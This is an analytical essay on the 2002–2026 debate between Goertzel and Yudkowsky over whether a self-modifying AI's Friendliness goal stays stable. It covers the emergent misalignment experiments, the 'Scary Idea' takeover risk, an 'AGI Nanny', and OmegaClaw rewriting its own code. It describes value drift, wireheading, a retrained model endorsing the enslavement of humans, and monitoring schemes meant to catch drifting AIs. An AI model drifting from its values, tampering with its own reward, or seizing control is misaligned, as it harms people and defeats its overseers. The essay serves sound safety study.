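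Goertzel summarized the design twice. In *Novamente goal system*, a draft book section he posted to SL4 in March, Goertzel (2002) explained that Friendliness would be the chief goal and that the AI would therefore modify itself to become more Friendly. In a May essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) added that people would have to teach the AI what is Friendly, because the idea is too subtle to program in as rules. Both summaries are accurate, but neither mentions that the AI should treat its supergoal as an uncertain estimate, the part of the design most relevant to his objections.

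The omission matters because in March Goertzel considered rescuing Yudkowsky's idea by giving the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very difficult to ensure. Yudkowsky had already rejected such a goal because it would preserve the programmers' mistakes. He was at least as worried about bad values persisting as about good ones changing. In February 2002, he wrote that without additional machinery he feared goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when people would regard them as stupid and wrong.

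### Concrete values and abstract ones

Goertzel's main objection in May came from the dual network, his combination of a hierarchy and a web of associations. Goertzel applied it to values as follows:

1. Concepts become more abstract towards the top of the hierarchy, and the part of a mind that deals with an abstract concept also has much control over the parts that deal with its special cases.
2. Values belong to this network, so the most abstract ones should be at the top.
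3. Being good to humans is a rather concrete value. Yudkowsky puts it at the top anyway, with more general values beneath it.
4. The dual network is an attractor for complex systems, so repeated self-modification will soon rearrange the values to fit it.

He thought that anyone who started with Friendliness as the top value was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later. He also considered Friendliness an unnatural value for a mind very different from a human one. An AI that valued life in general might derive "value human life" as one rule among many, and give it about as much weight as people give rules about cows.

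On 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused the ordering of concepts with the ordering of goals. A mother whose daughter is ill may study statistics to judge which treatment works best. Statistics is much more abstract than her daughter, but she studies it for her daughter's sake. It would therefore appear near the top of a diagram of her concepts but near the bottom of a diagram of her goals.

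Yudkowsky added that goals mostly involve what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are moderately abstract. One example is "chair", which falls between "furniture" and "kitchen stool". People can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but they can't picture furniture in general. He thought that much of Friendliness was at this middle level, and that even very abstract values could be stable if the AI kept getting feedback on them (a yes/no button might be enough) and had firm links between them and concrete cases.

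The reply is strong, though calling Goertzel "confused" is not quite fair. He had claimed for years that the two orderings roughly match in any working mind, so he was applying a hypothesis that Yudkowsky did not share. The mother is a problem for that hypothesis, and so are some of Goertzel's own examples. In the same essay, he listed "value oneself extremely highly" among the basic values of human beings, and suggested that "value and protect children" might be another. Oneself is about as concrete as a value can get. Goertzel held that people have dual networks, so a mind with a dual network can evidently keep concrete values at the top. He could have answered that people do not rewrite their own brains, but his argument would then depend entirely on step 4, and nobody had shown that the dual network is an attractor even for simple populations of magicians. Goertzel admitted that it was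 only a hypothesis, though he thought his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments.

Yudkowsky himself had raised a related worry that does not depend on the dual network. In a passage quoted on a mailing list in September 2000, he observed that the best way to play chess is the same for a friendly AI as for a hostile one. Most tasks are like this, so an AI would learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about Friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle". His partial remedy in *Creating Friendly AI* was for the AI to put most of its effort into improving itself but also keep helping the people around it, so that it would continue to learn from experience what Friendliness involves.

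### When everything else in the mind changes

Novamente's design included a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. In March, Goertzel explained that engineers could imitate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by constantly feeding activation to this goal and encouraging links that made other goals special cases of it. He presented this as a matter of choosing the right settings. By May he was making a much stronger objection, calling a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top "intrinsically unworkable".

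In March he doubted that the goal would keep its meaning. Meaning in his theory consists of relations, so a rewrite could change the goal's meaning without changing the node for Friendliness. Suppose an AI links Friendliness to happiness, and recognizes happiness partly from people's smiles and partly from what they tell it. A rewrite then makes it much better at reading faces and slightly worse at understanding speech. "Happy" now means "smiling" more than it did before, so the AI will try harder to make people smile.

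Goertzel also described a version in which the AI makes a definite mistake. It modifies itself to stay Friendly, but a small error leaves it a little worse at judging what is Friendly, and it then plans its next modification with this poorer judgment. He thought some such error was almost inevitable, and that the question was whether these errors would build up. Yudkowsky seemed to him to assume that an AI intelligent enough to rewrite itself would make too few errors for this to matter. In *Creating Friendly AI*, however, Yudkowsky relied at least as much on the AI's ability to correct errors.

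That book comes closest to an answer about meaning when it distinguishes Friendliness from the AI's estimate of it. The estimate can change without harm as long as the AI keeps comparing it with the same thing outside itself. Scientists have done this with the meter, which they defined first by the size of the Earth, then by a metal bar, later by a wavelength of light, and finally by the speed of light. Its length hardly changed, because they matched each new definition to the one before.

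But what the programmers meant by Friendliness is much harder to measure than the old bar, which scientists could measure by the new standard. An AI's ideas of "programmer", "mean" and "mistake" also depend on relations that can change. If it came to believe that people express their real wishes only when they are in a good mood, it would collect the wrong evidence in good faith. A permanent record of what the programmers said would help, but the AI would still have to interpret it.

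Yudkowsky had once started from almost the same premise as Goertzel and reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1999 message, he proposed spreading an AI's goals through its whole store of knowledge, so that they would "reassemble themselves" if its design changed. In *Summary*, a message from the same year comparing AI disasters, he wrote, "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." He kept the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* and called it self-production. If somebody deletes a fast sorting routine from a self-improving AI, the AI will notice and write another, because it has a use for one. Any subgoal that the AI could not reinvent would be unstable. This is close to Goertzel's account of thoughts whose magicians keep producing one another, but Yudkowsky wanted to use the effect to protect good values.

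Both men could be right about different kinds of damage. If an AI loses one of a hundred beliefs that support a goal, the other ninety-nine can restore it. But if all hundred shift slightly in the same direction, the AI has nothing left from which to rebuild the original beliefs.

### How fast a goal would drift

Goertzel gave no figures for value drift, but a simple calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on whether the damage is repaired. Suppose each self-modification preserves 99 percent of what remains of the AI's original notion of Friendliness. After 100 revisions, about 37 percent is left. If the AI or its programmers find and repair 95 percent of the damage each time, the loss per revision falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, and about 95 percent is left after 100 revisions (0.9995¹⁰⁰).

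The second result assumes that the chance of repairing an error does not depend on how much damage earlier errors have done. Goertzel argued that it does, because the AI uses the damaged notion to look for errors. If the repair rate is instead proportional to how much of the original notion is left, it starts at 95 percent and falls to 47.5 percent when half the notion is gone.

| Revisions | Left with no repair | Left with steady repair | Left when drift weakens repair |
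|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 92% |
| 300 | 5% | 86% | 51% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% | 12% |

The two kinds of repair give nearly the same result after 100 revisions but very different results after 500, so a trial of 100 revisions might not show which kind an AI had. A single percentage is a crude measure of a value. Real errors might also cancel out, or one error might do most of the harm at once.

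Yudkowsky had thought about independence in terms of the programmers' errors. If they taught the AI something false by mistake, it could find the error using the reasoning methods they had also taught it, unless the same mistake had corrupted those methods. A deliberate lie would be far worse, because programmers who lied about one thing might also have lied about how to detect lies, and the AI could no longer rely on anything they had told it.

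Yudkowsky also proposed a safeguard in case AIs had to improve by evolution. The AIs would screen each new generation for harmful changes twice, first with a tenth of the available computing capacity and then with all of it. The first screening should be good enough to catch every harmful change by itself. If any got past it, people should abandon the process as unsafe. He expected about a thousand harmful changes to pass the first screening and fail the second before one passed both, so people would have plenty of warning.

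The two screenings would give a warning only if they failed for different reasons. If both used the same faulty notion of Friendliness, a change that fit the fault would pass both without a warning. Yudkowsky's suggestion of keeping copies of the original AI to watch for problems is better in this respect, because an old copy's judgment would not drift. But the copy might not understand what a much more intelligent successor was doing.

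### Weather and thermostats

In early May, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on the 3rd. He wrote that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable, and that intuitions about it are probably wrong. People had been content with informal arguments about the stability of weather systems until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's earlier work on chaos became well known. Goertzel suspected that the real study of goal systems would not begin until researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

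Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, makes choices. He argued that anyone who saw a mind's self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that kept it from being random, and so could not build a Friendly AI. He did not think these forces would appear on their own, so the designers had to understand them well enough to build them in. The designers had "screwed up the job completely" if the result looked to an observer like a complicated physical process rather than a mind trying to improve itself.

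An example in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* helps to separate what is right in each position. A thermostat switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. The air in the room moves chaotically, and nobody could say where a given speck of dust will be in an hour. But it is easy to predict that the temperature will be about 73, because the thermostat corrects any departure from it. Chaos in a system therefore doesn't prevent people from predicting what the system controls.

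That prediction depends on the thermostat's sensor being accurate. If the sensor slowly comes to read five degrees too high, the thermostat will just as reliably keep the room at 68. A self-modifying AI's standard of Friendliness plays the role of the sensor, and it is one of the things the AI revises. Yudkowsky was right that correction changes the problem, but somebody still has to find out whether the standard of correction is stable, as Goertzel argued.

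Goertzel's call for experiments is sensible, but the dispute was about AIs that can rewrite their own code, and an AI with the mind of a chimpanzee presumably could not. His weather argument also counts against his claim that a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top was virtually guaranteed to collapse. If nobody could predict the stability of goal systems from first principles, he had no basis for that claim. He acknowledged that everyone in the discussion, including him, was offering only informal arguments. In his May essay he wrote that nobody had the mathematics to estimate how likely an AI was to lose its Friendliness. He intuitively thought the probability was extremely high, whereas Yudkowsky apparently thought it was fairly low.

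### Emergence as an explanation

These arguments reflected a disagreement over how much of a mind its builders have to design. Yudkowsky admitted in *Creating Friendly AI* to a prejudice against the word "emergence", because people used it to make claims that nobody could disprove or do anything about, such as that hostility might emerge in an AI. He granted that such a prediction might still be true, but he wanted a specific account of how the failure would happen.

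By that standard, Goertzel's arguments vary in quality. His story of an AI that slightly damages its own judgment and then relies on it is specific. It sets out the steps and suggests remedies, such as having someone else check the work. But he also predicts that self-modification will turn a hierarchy of values into a dual network, without describing the steps that would lead to that result.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing, Yudkowsky (2002) extended the criticism to theories of intelligence. He argued that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy" and kept looking for one simple principle from which everything else would follow. Knowing that bicycles consist of atoms, for example, does not tell anyone how to build one. In his view, intelligence needs many specialized parts that depend on one another. He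 also called semantic networks, which represent knowledge as nodes and links, "poisonous to AI research".

Webmind and Novamente both used nodes and links, but they had separate components for reasoning, language and learning, so they were not built on a single principle. The criticism applies better to the psynet model as a theory of why such a collection of components would become a mind.

Yudkowsky argued most sharply against emergence as an explanation in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He suggested taking a sentence such as "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" and deleting the word "emergent", or replacing it with "magical". The reader can still predict just as much about intelligence, so the word explained nothing. He accepted saying that one thing arises from another if an account of the mechanism follows. Goertzel's definition of an emergent pattern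 partly answers this objection because it lets him identify what has emerged once it exists, but it doesn't help him predict what values will emerge in a mind that nobody has built.

### Easy values and Hard values

Goertzel planned to start with values that fitted the dual network. Novamente had a PleasureNode, which he compared to the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in the brain, and the system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. As Goertzel described it in May, the engineers wired the node to respond when Novamente created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that had been useful. He called such values Easy because a program can measure them mathematically from its first day.

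The system's own health was another value that a program could easily recognize. Goertzel thought that an AI might not, in theory, need to value itself, because it would see that it was useful to others. But his team found that its early prototypes had to recognize immediately that using up all the memory was bad, without deriving this from the good of the universe.

The Hard values include a concern for life and for the happiness of others, which he called compassion and considered the key to having future AIs treat humans well. A young Novamente would have no concept of life or happiness, so nobody could wire its pleasure to them. Once it had formed these concepts from experience, its mind would probably be so complicated that engineers would struggle to change it safely. The concept of human happiness would be hard to find because it would be spread over many nodes and links. Connecting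 it to the PleasureNode might distort it, and the system might well undo the connection when it next modified itself.

Goertzel therefore preferred to teach the Hard values. Teachers would raise the system's pleasure directly when it was around living things or happy people, until it learned to value them. The system would need cameras, microphones and some ability to read emotions, which Novamente lacked and the team had put off for at least a couple of years. Otherwise, he warned, an AI could reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy.

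He expected the Easy values to drift least under self-modification, the Hard values to drift more, and narrower rules such as "be good to humans" to drift most. He gave the Hard values "at least a prayer of survival". This ranking is a serious weakness in the plan if the aim is to protect people. The values most likely to last would protect people least, because a machine can create, vary and preserve patterns without any people around.

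Even if a Hard value survived, it could lead to conduct that people would find appalling. Goertzel distinguished basic values from the rules people derive from them. He pointed out that nearly all humans value human life, yet many Americans accept capital punishment while people in other countries consider it barbaric. An AI that still cared about happiness after a thousand revisions might have derived rules from it that none of its teachers would accept.

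The PleasureNode has a further problem, which Yudkowsky had described as wireheading, after the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's pleasure center. An AI whose goal is to satisfy a node in its own program might set the node to its maximum. Yudkowsky's design avoids this as long as the AI aims at real Friendliness, since changing an internal number would not help anyone outside the AI. Goertzel did not discuss the danger in his essay.

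Goertzel's other remedy, from March, was to keep the AI in regular contact with people. Culture helps human minds keep the same definitions of concepts as the minds around them, so an AI that lived among friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness. In terms of the drift calculation, the humans would supply repairs that did not depend on the AI's own damaged judgment. This may be his best suggestion in the dispute, though he said it was not "a demonstrable panacea".

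Goertzel's plan works only if the AI keeps paying attention to people, and a year earlier he had predicted that AIs would find one another more interesting. An AI that spent nearly all its time with other AIs would presumably adopt their definitions instead of people's. Yudkowsky's uncertain supergoal would help here, because an AI that regards its idea of Friendliness as an estimate has a reason to keep consulting the people who know more. The two proposals are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Goertzel never claimed that his plan was safe, and thought it "anybody's guess" whether a system beyond human control would keep its original values. Ten years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still considered it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and looked for ways to improve the odds.

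### Retraining a model's values

Experiments of the kind that Goertzel wanted became possible with large language models, although in these experiments it is people who modify the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

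This is a case of what Goertzel had feared in March 2002, since a change in one part of the system altered its apparent values elsewhere. Another result from the study fits his theory of meaning. When the researchers rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider effect disappeared. What the model learned from similar code therefore depended on what the code was related to.

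Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training such a damaged model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. The damage was easy to reverse, at least for people who knew about it and still had a sound standard to compare the model with, like the friendly humans in Goertzel's remedy. The model did not have to notice the fault or plan its own retraining, which is where Goertzel expected errors to compound.

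## How the assumptions fared in Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

In 2008, some of Novamente's code went into OpenCog, an open-source AI project. Goertzel and his colleagues have since been rebuilding OpenCog as Hyperon, which they want to run on large networks of ordinary computers. The three systems show which parts of the psynet model Goertzel kept in his later designs. None of them has become a general intelligence, so they don't test his theory of how one would behave. New colleagues or funders may also have influenced his changes of mind as much as anything the software did.

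### From magicians to a shared store of knowledge

In the psynet model, magicians hold a mind's knowledge and also act on one another. OpenCog largely separated these jobs by storing knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links, and having separate programs work on it. Goertzel's 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* names three of these programs in Hyperon. PLN draws conclusions from uncertain statements, MOSES evolves small programs and tests them, and ECAN distributes attention. Webmind distributed attention by a rule that Goertzel traced to Peirce. The essay doesn't mention the dual network, although in 2021 Goertzel still listed it among the basic principles of mind.

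Hyperon may bring back something like magicians. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, cites Goertzel's 2024 proposal for a "goal-guided algorithmic chemistry" as a possible core for Hyperon. An algorithmic chemistry is usually a population of small programs that act on one another to make new programs, which roughly describes magicians. Goals would guide this version, whereas the thoughts in Goertzel's 1996 model only had to keep themselves going.

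His account of where intelligence comes from also became more specific. In the 1990s he expected it to emerge from the right mix of magicians. For OpenCog he proposed "cognitive synergy", the idea that components with different kinds of memory and learning should help one another when they get stuck. For example, a robot's reasoning program might have too many possible inferences to follow when the robot is trying to open an unfamiliar box. The program could use a memory of a similar box to choose which ones to try first.

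Cognitive synergy is easier to test than the dual network. If reasoning alone solves 20 problems in 100 and evolved programs alone solve 30, two independent methods should solve about 44 between them. If the combined system solves 70, the components are probably improving each other's results. Goertzel's 2026 essay includes no such comparison for Hyperon.

By 2010 Goertzel no longer expected the overall structure of a mind to form by itself. One research group planned to test thousands of simulated animals with slightly different brains, then repeatedly select and adjust the best until it found a combination of brain areas that produced intelligent behavior. In *Making Minds from Memristors?*, Goertzel (2010) called it "very naive" to expect a good cognitive architecture to emerge from simple experiments like these. In 1997 he had thought nobody could yet say whether it was better to build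 a dual network by hand or let one grow. He cited no new experiment for his later view, so his remark is weak evidence that the basin of attraction is narrow.

### OmegaClaw

The fullest recent account of Hyperon's progress is *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast interview published by Liron Shapira. Goertzel said his team had spent three years on infrastructure that "now basically works", and was moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He was most excited about OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with a symbolic memory and some logical reasoning. It remembers what it has done and why, and it can rewrite its own code during a conversation.

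Goertzel said that for the first time in his research career, "more capability by far popped out" of a system, OmegaClaw, than he thought he had put in. His evidence for this apparent emergence is his impression from using it. He gave no test scores and said that the improvement does not necessarily show up on benchmarks. Much of OmegaClaw's ability also comes from its language model, just as some of Webmind's came from linguists' rules. A fair test would compare OmegaClaw, on the same tasks, with an agent that has the same language model but an ordinary memory.

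OmegaClaw has already made small mistakes. It has misunderstood what its user wanted and done something else, and it has broken its own code while rewriting it. The team now has it try changes on a clone first. In 2001 Goertzel predicted that AIs would test changes on clones, but back then he saw the clones as a source of drifting values. At the time of the interview OmegaClaw did not yet have Hyperon's goal system, so we can't judge from its mistakes whether that system works.

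### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel recalled in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York in 2000 and tried to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. In 2008, the Singularity Institute helped fund the start of OpenCog and made Goertzel its director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog. In 2010, people influenced by the institute's views told Goertzel they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

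He replied on 29 October in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims and answered each:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. He found this plausible but was not convinced.
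2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine that started with roughly human values would soon lose them. He doubted this, because human values have changed many times and seemed to him fairly robust.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning a rapid rise in intelligence that people could not stop. He thought this possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human.
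4. A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless the AI had a provably Friendly design. He had no strong sense of how likely this was.

The second answer is the weakest. Human values have changed many times, but always in human brains, so their history tells us little about a rough copy of those values in a machine. In 2002 Goertzel himself expected "be good to humans" to drift more than an AI's other values.

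Goertzel mostly answered the last two claims by admitting that he didn't know. His uncertainty counts against near-certain doom but leaves room for a serious risk. For example, someone who saw a 50 percent chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50 percent chance that such a takeoff would end badly, would put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but he objected to treating a frightening possibility as a likely outcome. As in 2000, he worried more about malicious people using early AI systems.

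He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on an exact definition of Friendliness, which nobody had. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power must also have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". Here he was using an old assumption of the psynet model as an argument against proofs. The argument isn't sufficient, because a safety proof would only have to rule out certain actions, without predicting every thought.

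Goertzel's own GOLEM design wraps around another AI system and is supposed to keep its initial goals as its intelligence grows. He considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. By May 2024 he was more hostile to the whole approach, and titled an essay *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

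Instead of proofs, Goertzel's 2010 essay recommended building early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, studying their behavior, and developing a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue. Some critics disliked the comparison with toddlers because toddlers grow up. Others answered that growing up differs from understanding and redesigning one's own brain. The plan works only if dangerous tendencies show up in weak systems, or if a theory based on weak systems also holds for strong ones.

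By January 2012, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, listed their common ground in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), including the beliefs that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel also thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value. They still disagreed mainly about whether researchers should work out a theory of safe AI before building an AI. One reader could not see how Goertzel could accept so much of the institute's case and still not understand why his project alarmed people.

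### A hierarchy of goals after all

Goertzel and Pitt published their nine ways of improving the odds of Friendliness the following month. The third was to give an AI one or more explicit top goals, from which it would derive subgoals, and to have these goals govern a large share of what it does. The top goals were to be fairly stable and chosen for Friendliness to humans. Ten years earlier, Goertzel had called a hierarchy with Friendliness at the top "intrinsically unworkable".

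Goertzel and Pitt saw little reason to copy human motivation. They argued that people's goals are vague and often conflict, that people with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and that nobody can predict how a humanlike goal system would behave in a much more intelligent machine. A machine without a human body or childhood would also differ from people even if its designers copied human motivation. The paper does not answer Goertzel's earlier argument or mention the dual network on which it rested.

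The hierarchy Goertzel and Pitt proposed is looser than the one Goertzel had attacked. By then he had described Friendliness in terms of joy, growth and freedom, the sort of abstract values he thought would last. The AI would balance several top goals, and one of its aims would be to understand the others better, which resembles Yudkowsky's correctable supergoal. OpenCog would also keep some "spontaneous" activity that serves no explicit goal, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that other processes might lead an AI to act against its stated goals. Goertzel had therefore dropped his prediction that such a hierarchy would collapse, but he still thought that a goal system controls only part of what a mind does.

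They expected a kind of self-production to protect good values. A network of related concepts that described a goal well enough could influence the AI in much the same way even after the goal itself was gone. Habits of attention formed during ethical teaching would fade slowly and might resist unethical replacements. In 1999, Yudkowsky had hoped that integrated goals would do something similar. But a bad lesson learned early would also be hard to remove.

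OpenCog's experiments did not test any of this. Its characters in virtual worlds had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these goals to promote Friendliness.

### The other eight ways

The first two methods apply cognitive synergy to ethics. An AI's memory of past events would supply similar cases, its factual knowledge would supply principles, and its habits of attention would help it notice that a situation raises a moral question. Teachers would have to train all of these, beginning with simple things such as sharing, because an AI without that experience would learn little from being taught about justice.

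The fourth method is to keep early self-improvement slow and involve people in it closely. Goertzel and Pitt thought that an AI in regular contact with other minds was less likely to develop in an unwanted direction, which extends Goertzel's best suggestion from 2002. The fifth is to connect the AI to the Internet, and the sixth is to base its top goals on long discussions among people who disagree. The participants would look for a blend in which each of them recognized enough of what mattered most to them, rather than an average of their opinions. Yudkowsky had proposed letting a program work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but Goertzel and Pitt preferred to leave that work to people.

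Their seventh method is a community of AIs with similar ethics, whose members would correct any that went wrong. Goertzel had worried in 2000 that compassionate Webminds would fail to recognize selfish ones. AIs that could inspect one another's thoughts would recognize them more reliably. In the earlier example, a selfish Webmind averages 1.5 units per meeting if the others catch it half the time, but only 0.3 if they catch it 90 percent of the time.

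Inspection is easiest if the AIs store their knowledge explicitly, but most researchers doubted that a fully explicit system could become generally intelligent. OpenCog's designers had planned a method for translating one AI's thoughts into another's terms, but nobody had implemented it. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that a community offers no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest.

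The eighth method is to develop AI and the theory of its ethics together. An "AGI Nanny" could gain time for this. It would be an AI that polices the world, prevents anyone from building a more advanced AI too early, and gives up its power once people know enough. Goertzel had dismissed a global authority over Webminds in 2000, but he and Pitt saw no reason in principle why a Nanny couldn't succeed, though they didn't know how it could come to power ethically. It would need stable goals and no wish to modify itself radically, which would make it very different from the growing, self-organizing minds of the psynet model.

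The last method is to start sooner. The authors argued that the same ideas lead to slower progress on weaker computers, which would give ethics time to keep up. In 2026 Goertzel gave Shapira a different reason for haste. He would choose to double the speed of everyone's research because he thought his own group would still be first.

### Starting in the right basin

Goertzel still describes the problem in terms of attractors. He told Shapira that he doesn't expect people to manage to constrain a self-organizing superintelligence. But he thinks they can build one inside a basin of attraction of compassionate minds, "so it will converge to something nice", and then raise it well, as parents raise a child. He now thinks the starting point matters a great deal, though in 2001 he argued that it hardly mattered.

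As part of his case, he says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right architecture and enough intelligence will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. The argument uses fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a rule leaves some state unchanged. One well-known theorem of this type covers contractions, which are rules that always bring two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If each self-modification halves the distance between an AI's goals and some fixed set of goals, an AI that starts at a distance of 1 is less than 0.001 away after ten revisions. If each revision instead increases the distance by 1 percent, an AI that starts 0.01 away is about 1.4 away after 500 revisions.

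A contraction guarantees that the goals settle down, but not that they settle on something people would want. If every possible goal system moved towards the same benevolent one, even a cruel AI would become kind. Goertzel tried to show that this was likely and could not, so his argument presumably covers only AIs whose goals start in the right region.

Goertzel also could not prove that goals stay stable in an AI about as intelligent as a person. A superintelligence with enough computing power could simulate the effects of a change before making it, whereas a weaker AI would have to rely on rougher estimates. He compared this with genetic algorithms, which are easier to analyze as the population approaches infinity. The proof is missing for the stage that worries him most, between the first human-level AI and superintelligence. He expects AI to become significantly superhuman within six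 months or a year of reaching the human level.

The rest of Goertzel's case is that intelligence and values develop together. He told Shapira that one could perhaps, in principle, combine any level of intelligence with any goal, but that it matters more which combinations are likely. He had argued in 2025 that people will build AIs from human culture to serve at least some humans, so they will not pick minds at random. He also claimed that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people extend their compassion further than most other mammals.

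The point about random minds is fair, but the comparison with animals is selective. Goertzel and Pitt had noted in 2012 that people generally treat animal consciousness as a philosophical question and seldom change their diet because of it. Goertzel was also somewhat encouraged that training can influence language models' values. The experiments with insecure code support his belief that skills and values are connected, but they also show that training for one purpose can accidentally damage a model's values.

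### A network that nobody owns

In his 2026 essay on catastrophe, Goertzel sets a lower target than Friendliness. He wants AI to be "acatastrophic", meaning that it never destroys, enslaves or torments humanity, even if its values differ from ours. He thinks command and control has "quite limited and specialized utility" for this, and trusts a network of AIs with no central owner instead. The essay discusses seven conditions that affect the danger, such as how suddenly AI improves and whether its early uses favor attackers, and emergence matters most for two of them.

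One condition is that people can see what an AI is doing. Goertzel writes that they can read Hyperon's chains of inference, query its AtomSpace and trace how its attention moves. That should help them catch many simple faults. But if the psynet model is right, they will learn rather little about the whole from reading the parts. They also can't inspect the language model inside OmegaClaw in these ways.

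The other condition is whether somebody could copy the AI and use it for harm. Goertzel argues that a copy cut off from the network would lose much of its ability, because "the intelligence is in the network, not in the snapshot". Emergence makes the system safer here by making a stolen copy less useful, but it also weakens his argument about inspection, because the more a part depends on the whole, the less an inspector learns by reading it. Inspectors could try to study the whole network, but that would be a much bigger job.

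Goertzel concedes that an AI with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might be enough to help terrorists design a deadly pathogen, and that a determined state might rebuild much of the network for itself. The richest participants might also take over the network's government. He hopes that reputation scores, broad participation and constitutional limits will prevent this, but he calls it an unsolved engineering problem.
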